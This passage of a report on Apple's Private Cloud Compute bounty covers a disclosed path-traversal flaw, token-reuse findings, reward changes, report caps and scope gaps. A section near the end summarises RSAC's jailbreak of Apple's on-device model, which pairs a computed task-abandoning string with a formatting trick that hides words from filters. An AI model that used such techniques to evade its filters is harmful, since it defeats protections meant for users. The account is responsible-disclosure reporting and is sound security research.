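The study's evidence ended in December 2024, when the PCC bounty was ten weeks old. The main known result came later, when Drinor Selmanaj used the VRE to find a flaw in the software that sets up PCC nodes. Apple paid $150,000 for the flaw, which is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2026-20685. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) identifies Selmanaj as the founder and chief technology officer of the security company Sentry.

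### How the flaw worked

When a PCC node starts, a program called darwin-init fetches the node's configuration, then downloads and unpacks the software the node will run. It does this as root, the most powerful user on the system, before the node's normal services are running.

The software arrives in archives, single files that contain many others. Each file's name determines where it goes on the disk, so an unpacking program should reject any name that points outside the archive's folder. Sentry found that darwin-init did not always check for this. Someone who could supply an archive could therefore put files elsewhere on the disk, and those files would still be there once the node was running. Programmers call this path traversal, an old and well-understood kind of mistake.

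Two safeguards might have prevented the attack. Apple's function for validating the configuration was empty in the published source code. Apple had also made checking each package against its digital fingerprint optional, so an attacker who controlled the configuration could skip the check.

Selmanaj used the flaw to reconfigure splunkloggingd, the program that filters a node's logs, so that the node sent its telemetry (records of its activity) to a server Selmanaj controlled. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the records showed which app had made a request, what type of task it was and how long the answer took. They also included the number of tokens, the chunks of text a model processes, which indicates the length of a prompt. The published list contains no text from prompts or answers, but Apple's source code marks some of the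 exposed details as unfit for public logs.

The more worrying finding is that attestation, the proof of a node's software that a phone checks before sending a request, covered the installed software but not the settings files on the writable part of the disk. A node with altered settings therefore looked the same as a clean one. Apple fixed the flaw in PCC Release 5E290.3. In the CVE record, which MITRE (2026) published on 18 May, Apple describes the fix as better validation of file paths and does not mention attestation. If Apple changed nothing else, another bug that let an attacker write files could have a similar effect.

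### The severity score and the award

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave the flaw a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, which counts as medium. Cyber Security News attributes the score to Apple, but the record lists CISA as the source. CISA rated the loss of confidentiality as high and the loss of integrity (an attacker's power to alter things) as none, which seems inconsistent with an attack that writes files as root. Rating both as high would have produced a score of 8.1 under the standard formula, which is in the "high" band. CISA scored the flaw within an hour of publication, more than two months before Sentry explained what Selmanaj had done, so it probably had little information beyond Apple's short description.

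Apple described the flaw as one that might let "an attacker in a privileged network position" leak sensitive information. This matches the PCC reward category that pays up to $150,000 for getting sensitive information about a user out of the trust boundary from such a position. No other PCC category has the same maximum, so Apple almost certainly paid the full amount for this one. The same leak would have been worth up to $250,000 if an attacker could have caused it from anywhere on the internet.

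According to Cyber Security News, Selmanaj worked only in the VRE and did not touch Apple's production servers. The telemetry came from test requests, not from users. A researcher using the VRE controls the configuration that the virtual node receives, but a real attacker would first need a way to supply one inside the data centre, and nothing published so far shows how to do that. CISA recorded no known exploitation.

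Still, the VRE runs largely the same software as the real nodes, and Apple would have had little reason to pay the maximum for a flaw that existed only in its research tools. So the production software very likely had a weakness, but it is unclear how easily anyone could have reached it.

On 31 July 2026, Sentry promised a more detailed technical paper "in the coming weeks", but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. CVE-2026-20685 appears to be the only flaw in PCC's server software with a public CVE number. A single public CVE in two years might mean that PCC is well built, or that few people have looked hard at it.

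### Tests on the live service

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, a paper from the Hasso Plattner Institute and TU Darmstadt, tested the live service and focused on the long-lived and single-use tokens that let a phone use PCC anonymously.

The single-use tokens each worked between two and five times. The servers also accepted a single-use token from one Mac with the long-lived token from another, although Apple's documentation describes a check that the two belong together. Both behaviors depart from the published design, but neither exposed anyone's requests. The reuse mostly matters to Apple, which uses the tokens to ration a free service.

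Another finding concerns privacy more directly. Each single-use token comes with a stored value that ties it to the phone's long-lived token. Anyone who had both tokens and that value could work out which requests came from the same device, though not whose device it was. Apple limits the risk by giving all three only to the node that handles the request, so an attacker would have to compromise nodes first and could then link only the requests those nodes received.

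The team also found some evidence in Apple's favour. The model's answers did not depend on a user's earlier requests, as one would expect if PCC keeps no record of them.

### The October 2025 overhaul left PCC rewards unchanged

In October 2025 Apple announced the largest change to its bounty since opening it to the public. It doubled the top award to $2 million, for attacks that take over a device without any action by its owner. Bonuses can bring the total above $5 million. Apple did not mention PCC in the announcement, and the PCC amounts it listed in October 2026 were the same ones it set in 2024.

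| What the attacker achieves | Maximum before the overhaul | Maximum in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over a device remotely, with no action by the user | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Takes over a device remotely, after one click by the user | $250,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Gets sensitive data from a locked device in hand | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| Runs any code on PCC remotely | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
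| Gets a user's PCC request data remotely | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Gets a user's PCC request data from a privileged network position | $150,000 | $150,000 |

In 2024, Apple described its PCC rewards as comparable to those for iOS, but the maximum PCC reward is now half the maximum for devices. Two bonuses that don't apply to PCC widen the gap: 50% extra for flaws in test versions of Apple's software, and 100% extra for flaws that defeat Lockdown Mode, a setting for people at high risk of attack.

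Apple put the money into devices because it wanted rewards to match real threats. It said the only system-level attacks on iPhones it sees in practice come from mercenary spyware, which costs millions of dollars to develop. There are no known attacks on PCC users, but PCC handles far more kinds of work than it did in 2024, so a successful attack could now expose more.

The overhaul also introduced Target Flags, markers hidden in Apple's operating systems. A researcher who captures one proves how far an attack got, so Apple can approve the reward before it has a fix. Apple's list of supported platforms includes the iPhone, the Mac and its other devices, but not PCC. Partly to encourage newcomers, Apple also made permanent a $1,000 award for minor issues that it chooses to fix.

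By then Apple had paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020. Payments had slowed since 2022, from about $8 million a year to roughly $5 million. Apple says its devices have become harder to attack, which may explain the drop, but the total also depends on what Apple decides to reward.

### Limits on reports in 2026

In June 2026 Apple limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once. Apple told the Financial Times it did this because the number of AI-generated submissions was growing across the industry, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers who reach the limit must wait 30 days, but they can ask for a higher quota at any time. Apple has not disclosed the size of the cap, according to *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026).

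Under a harsher rule already in its guidelines, Apple may stop processing a person's reports for 180 days if they repeatedly submit ineligible ones, including AI findings that no person has validated. More than two such pauses can lead to permanent removal from the programme. Apple says that many people send it reports written by language models without proof, and that investigating them delays work on serious flaws.

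TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* cites the experience of curl, a widely used data transfer tool. The share of its bounty reports that were confirmed fell from more than 15% to less than 5% in 2025. A language model can write a plausible report in seconds, while an engineer may need hours to establish that the bug does not exist. But AI tools also find genuine flaws. Apple's iOS 26.6 update fixed almost 90 flaws, and Apple credited Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security with some of them. A cap on open reports slows down good and bad submissions alike, whereas the 180-day pause at least depends on the quality of what someone has sent.

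Both measures apply to Apple's whole bounty, including PCC. The pause could affect PCC researchers slightly more than others. Apple will still process a paused researcher's report if it comes with a captured Target Flag or a complete virtual machine that demonstrates the flaw on iOS or macOS. The guidelines do not extend that exception to the VRE, even though it is also a virtual machine. There is no public sign that either measure has delayed a PCC report, and Apple had fixed Selmanaj's flaw before the cap began.

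### The complaints of Bynario and Mysk

Bynario, a seven-person security start-up, reached the cap on submissions after using ChatGPT to find more than 50 flaws in macOS in three weeks. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reported that Bynario had sent Apple eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026 before Apple's system blocked it. One finding it could not submit was a way for an attacker to gain full control of a Mac, and TechSpot valued it at up to $200,000 on the black market.

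Apple contacted Bynario and began reviewing its findings after the Financial Times took up the story. The cap was not absolute, since Bynario could have asked for a higher quota. But bounties are meant to attract small firms with a record of valid reports, and Apple seems to have noticed the problem only after the newspaper contacted it.

The security researchers who publish as Mysk reported a macOS flaw in October 2025, and Apple fixed it in March 2026. After five months of discussion, Apple told them that someone else had already reported it, so they would get no reward. *No Bounty for Mysk* (Tsai, 2026) collects their posts, in which they doubted the explanation and said they would stop using the programme.

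Apple pays only for the first complete report of a flaw, and outsiders cannot check who was first. Two people can easily find the same bug, so Mysk's suspicion does not prove that Apple treated them unfairly. If Apple was right, though, it had known of the flaw since October or earlier and took at least five months to fix it, although it says in its guidelines that it resolves most reports within 90 days. Tsai added more complaints in November 2026, including one from a researcher who planned to publish four months of findings.

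Both disputes matter for PCC, though neither involved it or an AI model, because researchers who study PCC use the same website and depend on the same staff to judge their work. Selmanaj's payment shows that the system can work well for a PCC report, but it is a single case.

### Prompt injection and unsafe output

Apple's current reward categories do not mention harmful or false output, or prompt injection, in which text from an outsider makes a model disobey its instructions. Apple requires an "exploitable security bug" that could threaten users and asks researchers to identify the security or privacy mechanism they bypassed.

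Some prompt injections would probably qualify. If one made an Apple assistant leak private messages, a researcher could identify the exposed data and the protection that failed. Apple also says it will consider any issue with a security impact on users, even outside its listed categories. A model that gives dangerous medical advice in response to an ordinary question is different, because nobody has bypassed a protection.

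The clearest published case falls between these two. Researchers at RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, attacked the smaller Apple Intelligence model that runs on the device. They combined a computed string of text, which made the model abandon its assigned task, with a formatting trick that hid offensive words from Apple's filters. RSAC's *Rotten Apples* reports that the attack succeeded 76% of the time over 100 randomly assembled prompts. The researchers tested whether the model would produce text it should have blocked, and the test did not involve stealing data. RSAC warned, though, that the damage in a real app would depend on what the app let the model see and do.

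RSAC reported the attack through Apple's security research portal on 15 October 2025. Apple strengthened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, released on 24 March 2026, and reviewed RSAC's article before publication. Apple's security staff therefore accept reports of at least some flaws in how its models behave, and fix them. RSAC did not say whether it received a reward, so the case does not show whether Apple pays for such reports.

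Apple also acted on a complaint about false output made outside the bounty program. In December 2024 the BBC complained to Apple that an Apple Intelligence summary of its news notifications falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. In January 2025 Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS. The BBC had a large audience and its own reputation at stake. The bounty offered nothing to an ordinary user who found the same error.

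Researchers who study models may also have less legal protection. Under Apple's *Terms and Conditions*, people who reverse-engineer Apple's software for the bounty do not breach its licences if they do "good-faith security research" within the programme's scope and intend to report it responsibly. It is unclear whether that covers reverse-engineering to study a model's biases. The Hasso Plattner and Darmstadt team did roughly this, and found that the PCC model's answers to moral dilemmas and tests of racial bias differed from those of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini.

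### Third-party models and hardware

The terms also exclude third-party services, and Apple tells researchers in its guidelines to report flaws in other companies' hardware and software to those companies. So a flaw in ChatGPT goes to OpenAI, even if a user reached ChatGPT through Apple Intelligence. Apple's part of that connection, such as the code that selects what to send, should still be in scope.

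The models Apple built with Google's Gemini technology are harder to classify. Apple calls them Apple Foundation Models, so the exclusion that covers ChatGPT should not apply to them. But if a weakness came from Google's technology, an outsider could not tell which company was responsible.

PCC on Google Cloud raises the same difficulty with hardware. Apple has promised access to live nodes through its bounty, which implies that it will pay for at least some flaws there, and it counts every component as part of what it must protect. But under the general rules, a report about a flaw in an NVIDIA, Intel or Google chip could still belong with another company, even if the flaw exposed Apple users' requests.
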